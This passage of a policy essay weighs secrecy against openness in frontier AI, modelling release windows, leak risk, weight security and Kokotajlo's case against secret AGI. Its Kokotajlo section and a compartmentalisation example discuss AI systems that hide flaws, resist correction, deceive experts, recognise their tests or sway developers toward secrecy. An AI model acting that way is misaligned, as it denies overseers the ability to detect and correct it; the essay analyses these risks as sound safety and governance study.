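Developers should not release a model just because λS exceeds λD, since many potential attackers are not sophisticated. After *t* years of restriction, an outsider still lacks a substitute with probability e^(−*λt*), so release raises the outsider's chance of access by that amount. At the baseline rates, after one year, release adds 39 percentage points for sophisticated adversaries and 50 for defenders. It adds nearly 100 points for people who would misuse a public model but could never steal or rebuild a private one, because their rate is close to zero.

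A model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λS = 2, λD = 0.5) but get five times as much use out of the model. After a year, release has added 5 × e^(−2) ≈ 0.68 units of useful capability for the adversaries and e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 for the defenders.

A developer can lift a mistaken restriction, but nobody can recall published weights. However, a release also reaches defenders no developer would think to invite. The volunteer who maintains an obscure piece of software often knows its weak points better than a large security team does.

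Commey compares four policies, using 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs:

| Policy | Who gets the model | Combinations in which it came out best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Users whom the developer admits and can monitor | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders first, then everyone | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Everyone, though experts can remove the safeguards | 43.6% |
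| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Everyone | 6.8% |

Each policy is best in some combinations, and which one is best depends heavily on the amount of misuse by unskilled attackers. Controlled access was best in 2.5 per cent of the combinations with the least such misuse and in 38.2 per cent of those with the most. Safeguards help in the model because they deter casual users, even though experts can remove them.

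The percentages in the table are not probabilities. Commey's inputs are illustrative, and allowing them a wider range raised the share for controlled access from 18.3 to 32.3 per cent. In the baseline example, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, just ahead of open weights with safeguards. The model allowed two years at most, so Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation. That window is also much longer than rivals usually needed to catch up in 2026. Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most, such as how long a sophisticated adversary takes to find a substitute. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what a developer should find out before a release than for choosing a policy.

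### Whether defenders can finish first

In a defender-first window, selected defenders get a model before the public does. Early access protects no one until the defenders have used the model to find weaknesses and deployed fixes. They need to do this before an adversary obtains a substitute or the window closes.

Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders deploy protection and *τ* the length of the window. The probability density for a defender finishing at time *t* is *μ*e^(−*μt*), and the chance that the adversary still has nothing at that time is e^(−λS·*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives the chance of success:

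*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + λS) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + λS)*τ*)).

The result depends heavily on which side is quicker:

| | Quick defenders | Slow defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment rate *μ* | 2.5 a year (4.8 months on average) | 0.5 a year (2 years on average) |
| Adversary's rate λS | 0.95 a year (12.6 months on average) | 4 a year (3 months on average) |
| Length of window *τ* | Half a year | One year |
| Defender finishes first | 59.6% | 11.0% |
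| Adversary gets a substitute first | 22.6% | 87.9% |
| Window closes before either | 17.8% | 1.1% |

A longer window could raise quick defenders' chance to at most 72 per cent. Slow defenders would gain almost nothing from one, because the adversary usually finishes within months, and even an endless window would leave their chance at about 11 per cent. They need to work faster instead, because their chance in the same one-year window would rise from 11 to 38 per cent if they also took 4.8 months on average.

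The formula describes one typical defender. If every defender protects only its own systems, about 60 per cent of the quick ones would be safe on average. But sometimes an attacker needs only one unprotected system, such as one run by a careless supplier to a large company. The chance that ten quick defenders, working independently, would all finish within half a year is about 3 per cent, even if no adversary obtained a substitute in that time.

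Commey also leaves out leaks from the selected defenders. Admitting more organisations protects more systems but gives adversaries more places to break in. If a developer admits fifty organisations, and intruders get at the model through each of them at a rate of 0.01 a year, λS rises by 0.5 and the quick defenders' chance falls from 60 to 55 per cent.

### Mythos Preview, Astra and the October disclosures

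On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme of limited access to Claude Mythos Preview for selected defenders. According to the AI Security Institute, another closed model was about as good at hacking by 30 April. Around the start of October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that its weights had been out for over a month. His comparison is a judgement, not a measurement, but if it is right, the selected defenders had about five months before anyone could download a comparable model.

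Even if no adversary had obtained a substitute earlier, a five-month window would give a quick defender a 65 per cent chance of finishing and a slow one a 19 per cent chance. In this case the window closed when a rival released its model, not on a date Anthropic chose. Such a release ends the adversaries' advantage in access, because excluded defenders can download the same weights on the same day. Attackers still have an advantage, since they need only one working attack, while defenders have to test their repairs and get them to every user.

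According to Axios, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would also limit access to its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, giving only a small group of testers its full cyber capabilities. Such limits mainly stop unskilled attackers. They can also shut out a defender in an emergency, as happened to Hugging Face, and Commey suggests that providers prepare a special mode for incident responders whose identity they have verified.

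In October 2026 people disclosed so many critical software vulnerabilities, including PHP2Shell and flaws in the code-hosting service GitLab, that some began to speak of "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. He now largely stands by this but is nervous about it. He expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, and he thinks "fine" understates the trouble for anyone who was not already expecting some. He writes that the chaos has so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and that public infrastructure has not gone down.

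Lambert also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. The model produced a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. The flaw it exploited is serious, but finding it is only one of several steps in an attack, because a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site.

The October disclosures are ambiguous evidence about whether the window worked, and their number doesn't show how many systems are now safe. Someone on the defending side knows about each disclosed flaw, and Lambert reports that people are building fixes, so some of the disclosures may result from months of repair work. But many critical flaws were evidently still there half a year after Mythos Preview appeared, and attackers can also learn about a published flaw before every user has installed the fix.

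The US government has tried to speed up the repairs. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects vulnerabilities found with AI, checks them, and passes the most urgent ones to government and infrastructure operators. The announcement included no figures for how quickly anyone fixes the vulnerabilities, which is what *μ* measures.

### Warnings about unfinished work

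Mythos Preview and Astra are finished models, and Commey's analysis also assumes that the developer already has one. While a project is still developing a system, outside defenders usually have no access to it. Without access, *μ* in the formula is zero, and the defenders have no chance of finishing first, however long the secret lasts. The time helps them only if the project warns or equips them. Hugging Face was neither warned nor equipped. OpenAI's investigation found that the main driver of the July break-in was one of its internal research models, which outsiders could not have studied beforehand.

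AI companies did give warnings in late 2026 about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to look for weaknesses in lattice-based encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026), it privately shared the results with several cryptographers in November. By 26 November, *Nature* was reporting speculation about a breakthrough.

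On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who had advance knowledge of the paper, posted a hash of its title (a code computed from the text). By the next morning somebody had worked out the title, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Anthropic published the paper that evening. The attack posed no practical danger, since it would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). One critic quoted by thezvi blamed the weeks of secrecy for an unnecessary panic.

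On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government bodies issued a more serious warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Financial Times named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that made the discoveries, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*.

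Most defenders had to act without knowing what the discoveries were. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* says the company had no details but would change its Firefox browser anyway. It assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used system, which would threaten a few valuable targets first. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, an Internet infrastructure company, had been briefed but could not share everything.

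The warning still gave clues about which methods were weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the methods that the NSA accepted as a stopgap with those it left out, and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption and digital signatures, were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Other experts pointed to one of these curves, P-256, although one of them told CNA that he saw no sign of a practical break. If the inference is right, adversaries can make it too, and they now know where to search.

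A warning can therefore speed up both sides. Suppose that without one, defenders do nothing and an adversary finds the weakness at a rate of 0.2 a year, and that a warning raises both sides' rates to 1. The chance that the adversary succeeds within the first year, before the repair, then rises from 18 to 43 per cent. The warning lowers the adversary's chance only over periods longer than about three and a half years, and eventually reduces it from certainty to 50 per cent. If the warning reveals less and raises the adversary's rate only to 0.4, it lowers the chance over periods longer than about seventeen months. These rates are invented, but they show why a project might warn people early while withholding the details.

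Some damage cannot be repaired even with a warning. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, and new encryption does not protect messages they have already recorded.

The repairs will also take very different lengths of time. CNA reports that a little more than half of the website certificates issued in November contain P-256 keys. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announces that from 15 March 2027 the browser will show a full-page warning for sites whose certificates depend on an issuing authority with a P-256 key. Google could set that deadline alone, about fifteen weeks ahead, because websites need Chrome's users. An executive order from June 2026 gives US government agencies until 2030 to move the keys of their most important systems to quantum-resistant methods, and until 2031 for digital signatures.

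Other systems have no single company in Google's position. In *Where else does P-256 live?*, Hurst (2026) found the curve in 16 of the 19 root certificates behind US caller ID and in 21 of the 24 unexpired ones behind mobile driver's licences. US telephone carriers sign each call so that the receiving carrier can check the number, and P-256 is the only method they must all support. Issuing stronger certificates won't fix this until every carrier's equipment can handle a second method. The organisation that manages the root of the Internet's domain name system plans to create its first P-256 key on 30 April 2027, six weeks after Chrome's deadline. It wrote that plan before the NSA's warning.

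## Small restricted teams

How much time defenders have depends partly on how many people know the secret. A project can keep that number small by admitting few members and showing each of them only what they need. This leaves fewer people who could leak the secret and makes it practical to check each member's background closely. A small team with one director can also stop quickly, because the director can shut down a training run within hours. Once weights are published, nobody can make users delete their copies.

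The same reasoning applies to a whole country. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a later halt might be easier to arrange if the US government merged the country's leading AI projects into one, because fewer developers would have to agree. They also rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as low in that case, but they reject the idea because they rate the risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and losing control of the AI as high.

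### How the risk of a leak grows with the team

Suppose each member of a team has the same chance *p* of leaking the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and members act independently. One member keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, an invented figure, a team of 20 has about a 2 per cent chance of a leak each year. The chance is 39 per cent for a team of 500 and over 99 per cent for a team of 5,000. Over five years the exponent becomes 5*N*, and the chance rises to almost 10 per cent for the team of 20 and 92 per cent for the team of 500.

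Rediscovery by outsiders limits how much delay a smaller team can add. This example uses the earlier hypothetical rate of 0.5 rediscoveries a year and assumes the code can otherwise spread only through leaks from the team. Cutting the team from 500 people to 20 then raises the mean time before the code spreads from 12 months to 23. Cutting the team again to 10 adds about two weeks.

The formula also treats *p* as fixed, although a smaller team may face more pressure per person. A foreign intelligence service that knows the names of all 20 members can concentrate on them. If it raised each member's *p* to 1 per cent, the yearly chance of a leak would be 18 per cent instead of 2 per cent. Members don't always act independently either, since a quarrel may drive several out at once. *N* also has to include former members, who still know the secrets. A team of 20 that replaces five people a year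 will have shared its secrets with 40 people after four years.

### Estimates from exposed conspiracies

Nobody has measured *p* for an AI project. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it for conspiracies to find out whether something like a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. He took three secrets that insiders had exposed, assumed that each had at least a 50 per cent chance of being exposed by the time it was, and calculated the smallest *p* consistent with that assumption.

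| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's Internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

At the lowest of these rates, a group that wants at most a 5 per cent risk of exposure over five years can have about 2,500 members. At the invented rate of 0.1 per cent, it can have ten. The chance of a leak within one year varies just as widely:

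| Team size | Invented *p* (0.1%) | Grimes's highest *p* | Grimes's lowest *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.008% |
| 500 | 39% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 71% | 2% |

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) argues that Grimes's method can't work because nobody can count the secrets that have never come out, so a sample of exposed ones is little evidence of how often secrets fail. Leaving out the successful secrets makes *p* look too high, which Grimes admits is possible. But Grimes also counted the entire staff of the NSA as knowing about PRISM, which makes *p* look too low. If only 300 of the 30,000 knew, the estimate would be a hundred times higher. The three cases also differ greatly. Doctors had published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals, whereas Edward Snowden took great personal risks to reveal PRISM.

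The philosopher M Dentith objects that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, discovered fraud in the FBI's laboratory but took no part in it. Hagen replies that such people still worked inside the institutions and were more likely than outsiders to find out. For an AI project, *N* should therefore include system administrators and anyone else who might come across the secret, even if they do no research.

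The mathematics also had problems. In Grimes's first version, the chance that a slowly dying group of 5,000 conspirators had ever been exposed peaked at 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, repaired the formula for groups that change in size and said that his conclusions, which assumed a constant size, still held. His yearly rate of exposure also cannot exceed 1, however many people are involved. As a result, a conspiracy of 714,000 drug-company employees takes just over three years to become 95 per cent likely to be exposed, compared with about one year under the simple leak formula. For groups the size of an AI company, the two formulas give similar answers.

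Whitehurst and Snowden also had different motives from an engineer who sells a training method to a rival. They were telling the public about wrongdoing, while the engineer wants money and has every reason to hide the sale. Larger teams surely leak more, but the table's estimates of leak risk for a team of 500 range from 0.2 to 39 per cent a year, and we can't tell from Grimes's data which end is closer to the truth for AI.

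### Who decides what to publish

Someone can also reveal a secret with good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help others develop defences, but it might also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

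In their model, *N* people each estimate an action's value to the world, with some random error. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so the action is harmful. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of thinking it beneficial. If anyone can act alone, the chance that somebody does is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is now the chance of a misjudgement. It is about 50 per cent for four people and 97 per cent for twenty. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, even if nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

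This supports tight control over release, but the decision rule matters more than the size of the team. If any one of five people can publish, the chance of a harmful publication is 58 per cent. It falls to 16 per cent if one named person decides, and to 3 per cent if publication requires a majority vote. The last figure assumes that the five make independent errors. Colleagues who own shares in the same company and read the same internal reports will often make the same errors, so a vote will reduce the risk much less.

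Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their reasoning, allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic of the group, or leave the decision to the group or an institution. The allowance can be large; in one version of their model, each of four people should act only if the action looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral. The curse also works in reverse when every member of a team can veto publication, because the most pessimistic member then decides and useful safety research may never appear.

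History supports the principle less than the model does, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede this in the 2016 version of their paper. People who acted against the consensus of their time were often right, and the model leaves out what they knew and others did not. The case for deferring to the group is strongest for irreversible actions such as publishing weights. Even then, one team's discipline is not enough if other companies hold an equally dangerous model, because any of them could release theirs.

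### Guarding weights and guarding ideas

A small team must still guard against theft. Protection of model weights is usually measured on RAND's five-level scale, published in 2024. Google DeepMind adopted a similar scale from 0 to 4 and matched it to RAND's. According to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a company needs about level 1.5 on DeepMind's scale to resist cybercriminals or well-funded terrorists and level 3 to resist a state such as North Korea. At level 4, the highest, it has some chance against a determined effort by the most capable states. In 2024 DeepMind put itself at level 0. A year later, Barnett and Scher judged that AI projects in general were still far from secure enough to stop a state. Reports from 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third level, which suggests some improvement, but a large gap remains.

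To reach the top level, a project would have to work more like a weapons laboratory than a software company. Aschenbrenner's list includes data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, and nobody could run code without approval from several people. Staff would need security clearances and would accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The NSA or a similar agency would keep trying to break in to test the defences. The machines that serve customers would need the same protection as those used for training. He expects these measures to take years to build, so a project that starts on them when it is close to AGI will have to choose between waiting and going ahead unprotected.

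Weights are easier to defend because they are large. If a data centre let only ten gigabytes a day leave the building, a thief would need a hundred days to get a terabyte of weights out, which would give the project time to notice. Such a limit doesn't protect an idea that fits in an e-mail or in someone's memory. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that people discussed their companies' methods at parties in San Francisco, and that a Chinese company could offer $100 million to anyone who had the secrets in their head. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had e-mailed practically everyone named on the paper about Google's Gemini model to offer them a senior job.

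He nevertheless wants companies to protect their methods first, because the methods they discover now will go into every later model, while the weights of any one model are soon out of date. He estimates that keeping these methods from China could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. Barnett and Scher also think companies probably neglect protecting their methods more than protecting their weights.

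The case of Linwei Ding, a Google employee whom a jury convicted in January 2026, shows that a theft may take little skill. According to the indictment, he copied text from Google's source files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. This helped him avoid immediate detection. Aschenbrenner thinks he was caught only because he was careless in other ways, such as starting companies in China soon after the theft. If that is right, Google's controls might have missed a more patient thief. Narrower access would have protected only the files Ding didn't need for his job.

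### What compartments cost

Compartmentalisation means giving each member only the information their task requires. Fletcher Prouty, who linked the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, described it as a way to keep plans secret and to limit the damage from any one leak. Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies could do the same, because thousands of people at the leading ones have access to the most important secrets but only dozens need the details of any one breakthrough. If a company cut the number of people who know a secret from 3,000 to 50, the yearly chance of a leak at the invented rate would fall from 95 to 5 per cent.

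Dividing a team into compartments limits what each leak reveals, but doesn't make leaks rarer overall. If a team of 500 splits into five groups of 100, each with its own secret, the yearly risk of a given secret leaking falls below 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the five leaks is still 39 per cent. A single leak then gives an outsider a fifth of the project instead of all of it. This protects a system that is useless without all its parts, but helps much less if a single part, such as the news that some method works at large scale, is most of what a rival needs.

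Restricting access also makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose each person who can see a piece of work has a 1 per cent chance of spotting a particular flaw in it. The chance that somebody spots it is 99 per cent if 500 people can look, 63 per cent if only 100 can, and 18 per cent for a team of 20. The chance of a leak follows the same formula, so each additional reader increases both the risk of a leak and the chance of finding an error. Flaws that appear only when two parts work together are even harder for a divided team to find. If one group designs the tests and another designs the training, perhaps nobody will realise that the model has learned to recognise the tests.

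Restrictions also slow the work. Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security might slow a company's research by 10 per cent, and that no company will want to slow down while its competitors don't. He argues that America is still better off if they all do, because slower research that stays secret gives the country a lead, which it wouldn't have if China stole the work at once.

This comparison assumes that secrecy would fail completely without strict security and succeed completely with it. Between those extremes, security increases the lead only if it slows rivals more than it slows the leader. Suppose both normally make twelve months' progress a year, and security cuts the leader's to 10.8. If rivals without access to the leader's secrets manage only eight, the lead grows by 2.8 months a year. If they can rediscover most of what they need and manage 11.5, it shrinks by 0.7. Nobody knows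 which is closer to the truth. The 10 per cent slowdown is also only illustrative, and Barnett and Scher list how burdensome secure-facility rules would be among the questions researchers still need to answer.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He made the most detailed recent case against closed teams in the group's 2025 piece *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that three to nine months usually pass between a new capability first appearing inside a company and the company announcing it. He expects a longer delay with AGI because the company could use the system to do its research, so fewer people would need to know about it, and because its leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown.

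However, the leaders would have a reason to tell the White House. An employee who raised the alarm might persuade a President who knew nothing about the project to stop it, but a President who already regarded it as a vital secret would see that employee as a traitor.

Kokotajlo expects that a few dozen people would study whether the system was aligned, meaning that it had the goals its developers intended. An equally small group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. This group would have to judge, for example, whether a system that behaves well is only pretending to be aligned, or whether to accept a slower and weaker design because people could understand it better. Each outside expert would add to the risk of a leak, so the group would invite few. Its members would also have strong incentives to conclude that they had not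 been taking enormous risks.

The FBI case shows that an informed internal critic may not be enough. Between 1992 and 1997, Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about unsound forensic work. They ignored him, and the problem became a scandal only when he made it public.

Some alignment mistakes are harmless because developers notice and correct them, but others lead the system to hide the problem or resist correction. Kokotajlo thinks that hurried, largely automated research will produce at least a few of the second kind, and that one may be enough for a catastrophe if the system is more capable than its developers and has wide access. He concludes that the most likely result of secret development is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned. His probabilities are hard to interpret because he describes five kinds of misalignment plus full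 alignment but gives figures for seven types, which add up to 95 per cent. He says it is very difficult to put numbers on these outcomes.

If the system turned out to be aligned, the small group that controlled it would have enormous power. They could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo also worries that leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear prosecution once they gave up control, and ask their AI how to avoid it. Goertzel and Pitt's distrust of self-appointed elites rested on a similar concern, though Kokotajlo is describing companies that now exist.

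He used to hold the opposite view because he thought openness would cause a race that someone careless or power-hungry would win. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so announcements will hardly speed them up. He also thinks China's government will find out about an AGI project whether or not Americans do. Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project while it stayed hidden from Congress. He also once believed the best protection against bad people with AGI was for good people to get it first, but he now thinks good people would be tempted to misuse it too.

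The argument is more convincing about who will check the system than about what they will miss. A larger group of critics will probably find more ordinary mistakes, but a system that can deceive the company's own experts may also deceive outsiders who see less of it. Commenting on a copy of the essay on LessWrong, one reader added that such a system would have its own reasons to prefer secrecy and might persuade its developers to break earlier promises of openness.

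### Where Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner disagree

Kokotajlo does not want companies to publish their weights, and he accepts that terrorists must not get them. Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories is mainly about weights and methods. A company could therefore follow much of both men's advice by guarding its weights and methods as a weapons laboratory would, while telling the public what its systems can do.

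Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree about China. Aschenbrenner thinks stealing methods is China's most likely way to stay competitive, and that good security can prevent much of the theft. Kokotajlo expects China to know what is happening even without the weights or code, and thinks publishing a safety argument would do little to help it race faster. Both can be right, since a spy may learn that a project has succeeded without learning how.

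Their more serious disagreement is about what a small group will do with a lead. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead so that the leading developer can spend an extra six months on alignment at a critical stage. He also thinks that a developer should test a possibly dangerous system on machines cut off from the outside world, which requires good security in any case. Kokotajlo thinks the extra months have little value if a few biased people use them to confirm their own decisions. The extra time for alignment also disappears if the group uses its lead to get further ahead.

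They also differ on how to treat staff. Aschenbrenner would monitor them closely, whereas Kokotajlo would let them comment publicly on the safety argument without anyone checking their posts first. If a company did both, its security officers would have to tell an honest warning from a leak after the post was public.

### Letting outsiders in

In 2016 Krakovna proposed that developers publish the code that sets an AGI's objective but withhold the code that pursues it, so that the public could check the goal without being able to build the system. This is hard with current models, which learn much of their behaviour from examples and rewards rather than following a short program. Kokotajlo's proposals instead rely on access to the model and its test results.

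Under Kokotajlo's proposals, once a company's models reached an agreed level on certain tests, it would have to publish the best scores of its internal systems. It would also have to publish a safety case, a document explaining why it thinks it is not endangering the public, and invite comments. At least ten thousand outside researchers would have heavily monitored access to every model the company was still using internally. Kokotajlo expects this to increase the brainpower available for studying the models by a factor of 10 to 1,000. He is less sure of these proposals than of his criticism of secrecy.

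These measures add very different numbers of people to the *N* in the leak formula:

| Measure | What outsiders see | People added who could leak weights or methods |
|---|---|---|
| Published test scores | What the system can do | None |
| Published safety case | The company's reasoning, perhaps with some details removed | None, if it removes the right details |
| Monitored access for 10,000 researchers | The model's answers | None, though all 10,000 could pass on answers |
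| Evaluators inside the company | Internal models and documents, as far as the company allows | Every evaluator |
| Protected whistleblowers | What the employee reports | The officials who receive the report |

However, even scores can help a rival. One reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that Kokotajlo's measures would show other American companies which research to pursue and help them raise money for it. Another replied that people in the industry and their investors mostly know this already, while the public can dismiss everything as hype until it comes from a credible source. The first reader also feared that if the companies that spend most on security also spend most on safety, forcing them to share would help their more reckless competitors.

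With ten thousand researchers, it is practically certain at the invented rate that within a year somebody will pass on whatever they can all see. They see only answers, though, so the main danger is distillation. If each researcher could send 1,000 requests a month, together they would receive ten million answers a month, compared with the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation. A rival would have to recruit a large share of the researchers to get that many quickly, and the company could set lower limits.

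Misuse is harder to control because safety researchers sometimes need a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and their legitimate tests can look just like an attack. The reader who raised this problem came to think that strict limits would make good monitoring possible, with people checking about one transcript in a thousand. At ten million answers a month, they would check up to 10,000 transcripts, which a small staff could manage with help from AI.

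Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, would see much more. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to accept them. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. At the invented rate, adding ten evaluators to a team of 500 would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 39 to 40 per cent, and adding them to a team of 20 would raise it from 2 to 3 per cent. Either increase is worth accepting if the evaluators find serious mistakes. Their independence is a bigger concern than their number. Evaluators whom the company chooses and pays, and who need its permission to publish, may end up with the same stake in good news as its staff.

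Whistleblower protection adds very few people to those who know the secret, and may even reduce *p*, because a worried employee can report concerns without going to a newspaper. But if each of 500 employees is free to go public alone, the unilateralist's curse applies, and the most alarmed employee decides for all of them. A company or government can avoid this by letting employees report to a body with security clearance that decides what to publish. That body has to be independent of the people it investigates. If it answers to a President who is already in on the secret, a whistleblower will face the problem Kokotajlo described.

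Kokotajlo concedes that the same few biased people would still make the final decision, though after hearing a wider range of views. One of his critics on LessWrong considers even that too hopeful, arguing that whoever sets the goals of a superhuman AI will have all the power, and that the government would probably take over any attempt by the developers to let the public choose those goals. Disclosure can still warn people that a small group is about to gain such power, but the warning helps only if they can act before that happens.

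## Large open contributor pools

Kokotajlo would let ten thousand outside researchers question a company's models, but the company would still monitor them and decide what to change. An open contributor pool goes further by letting anyone read the code and propose changes. Hibbard, Goertzel and Pitt hoped that many readers would catch mistakes that a closed team misses. Programmers have long made the same claim about ordinary software, where researchers can test the claim.

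### Linus's law

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the claim its best-known form in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called it Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. In the early 1990s Torvalds sometimes released more than one new version a day so that users could test each change immediately.

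Raymond thought this worked because people can look for bugs without coordinating with each other. If 557 developers all had to keep in touch with each other, they would need 557 × 556 / 2 = 154,846 links, but they need only 557 if each reports to a coordinator. Each person also uses the program differently and so finds different bugs. Contributors also select themselves, since only people who care about the software and understand it will submit a plausible fix. Torvalds corrected Raymond on one point, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

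Raymond argued that if Linus's law were false, a system as complex as Linux should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. This is better evidence about crashes than about security. Users run into crashes during ordinary work, but a security flaw may have no effect until someone sends the program an input that no honest user would send. To find the flaw before an attacker does, someone reading the code has to know what such flaws look like, have a reason to spend the time, and open the right file.

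Suppose 1,000 people use a program with a flaw in one file. If one in a hundred of them reads that file, and one in twenty of those readers would recognise the flaw, the chance that anybody finds it is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000, or about 39 per cent. If only one user in a thousand reads the file, the chance is about 5 per cent. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's similar caveat that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly.

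### Developer numbers and vulnerabilities

In 2009 Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams of North Carolina State University published a study of how many developers had changed each file in the Linux kernel. According to the abstract, files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as other files.

*Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely and Williams, 2008), an earlier report on the same kernel, describes the method. Meneely and Williams took the kernel in a 2005 version of Red Hat's Linux and the previous 15 months of changes, in which 557 developers altered 10,454 files. They then traced each vulnerability reported after the release to the files that needed repair, and by July 2008 they had 205 such files.

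In his 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely extended the count of vulnerable files to February 2010 and reached 284. People were evidently still finding flaws in the code up to five years after its release. In this later data, 44 per cent of the files that nine or more developers had changed were vulnerable, compared with under 3 per cent of the others. But only about 60 files had been changed by that many developers, and they accounted for less than a tenth of all vulnerable files.

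The study cannot show that extra developers cause vulnerabilities. Vulnerable files had also changed more often, 14 times on average compared with 4 for other files, and a busy file at the centre of the kernel may attract both more developers and more attackers. Meneely also counted people who changed a file, whereas Linus's law is mostly about people who read and test it. One result even favours Raymond, because files worked on by otherwise separate groups of developers were more likely to be vulnerable, perhaps because the groups were not checking each other's work.

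Meneely's later studies, also in RIT's list, help to separate these effects. In 2014 he and his colleagues examined 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even allowing for file size. Maintainers may ask more people to review risky code, so this does not mean that reviewers do harm. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped to fix security flaws, which suggests that reviewers' security experience matters more than their number.

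Changes by newcomers seem particularly risky. In the Apache web server, a change was twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability if its author was new to that code. A five-year study of a closed Cisco product found that larger teams and steady growth preceded better quality, while accelerating growth preceded worse quality. An open project can act on both findings by letting anyone read its code but being careful about whose changes it accepts.

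### Heartbleed and the XZ backdoor

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that much of the Internet used to encrypt its connections. An attacker could send a server a short message and ask for it back, while claiming it was much longer. OpenSSL did not check the length, so the server filled the rest of its reply with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The Register (2014) reported that the programmer responsible called the error "a really simple mistake".

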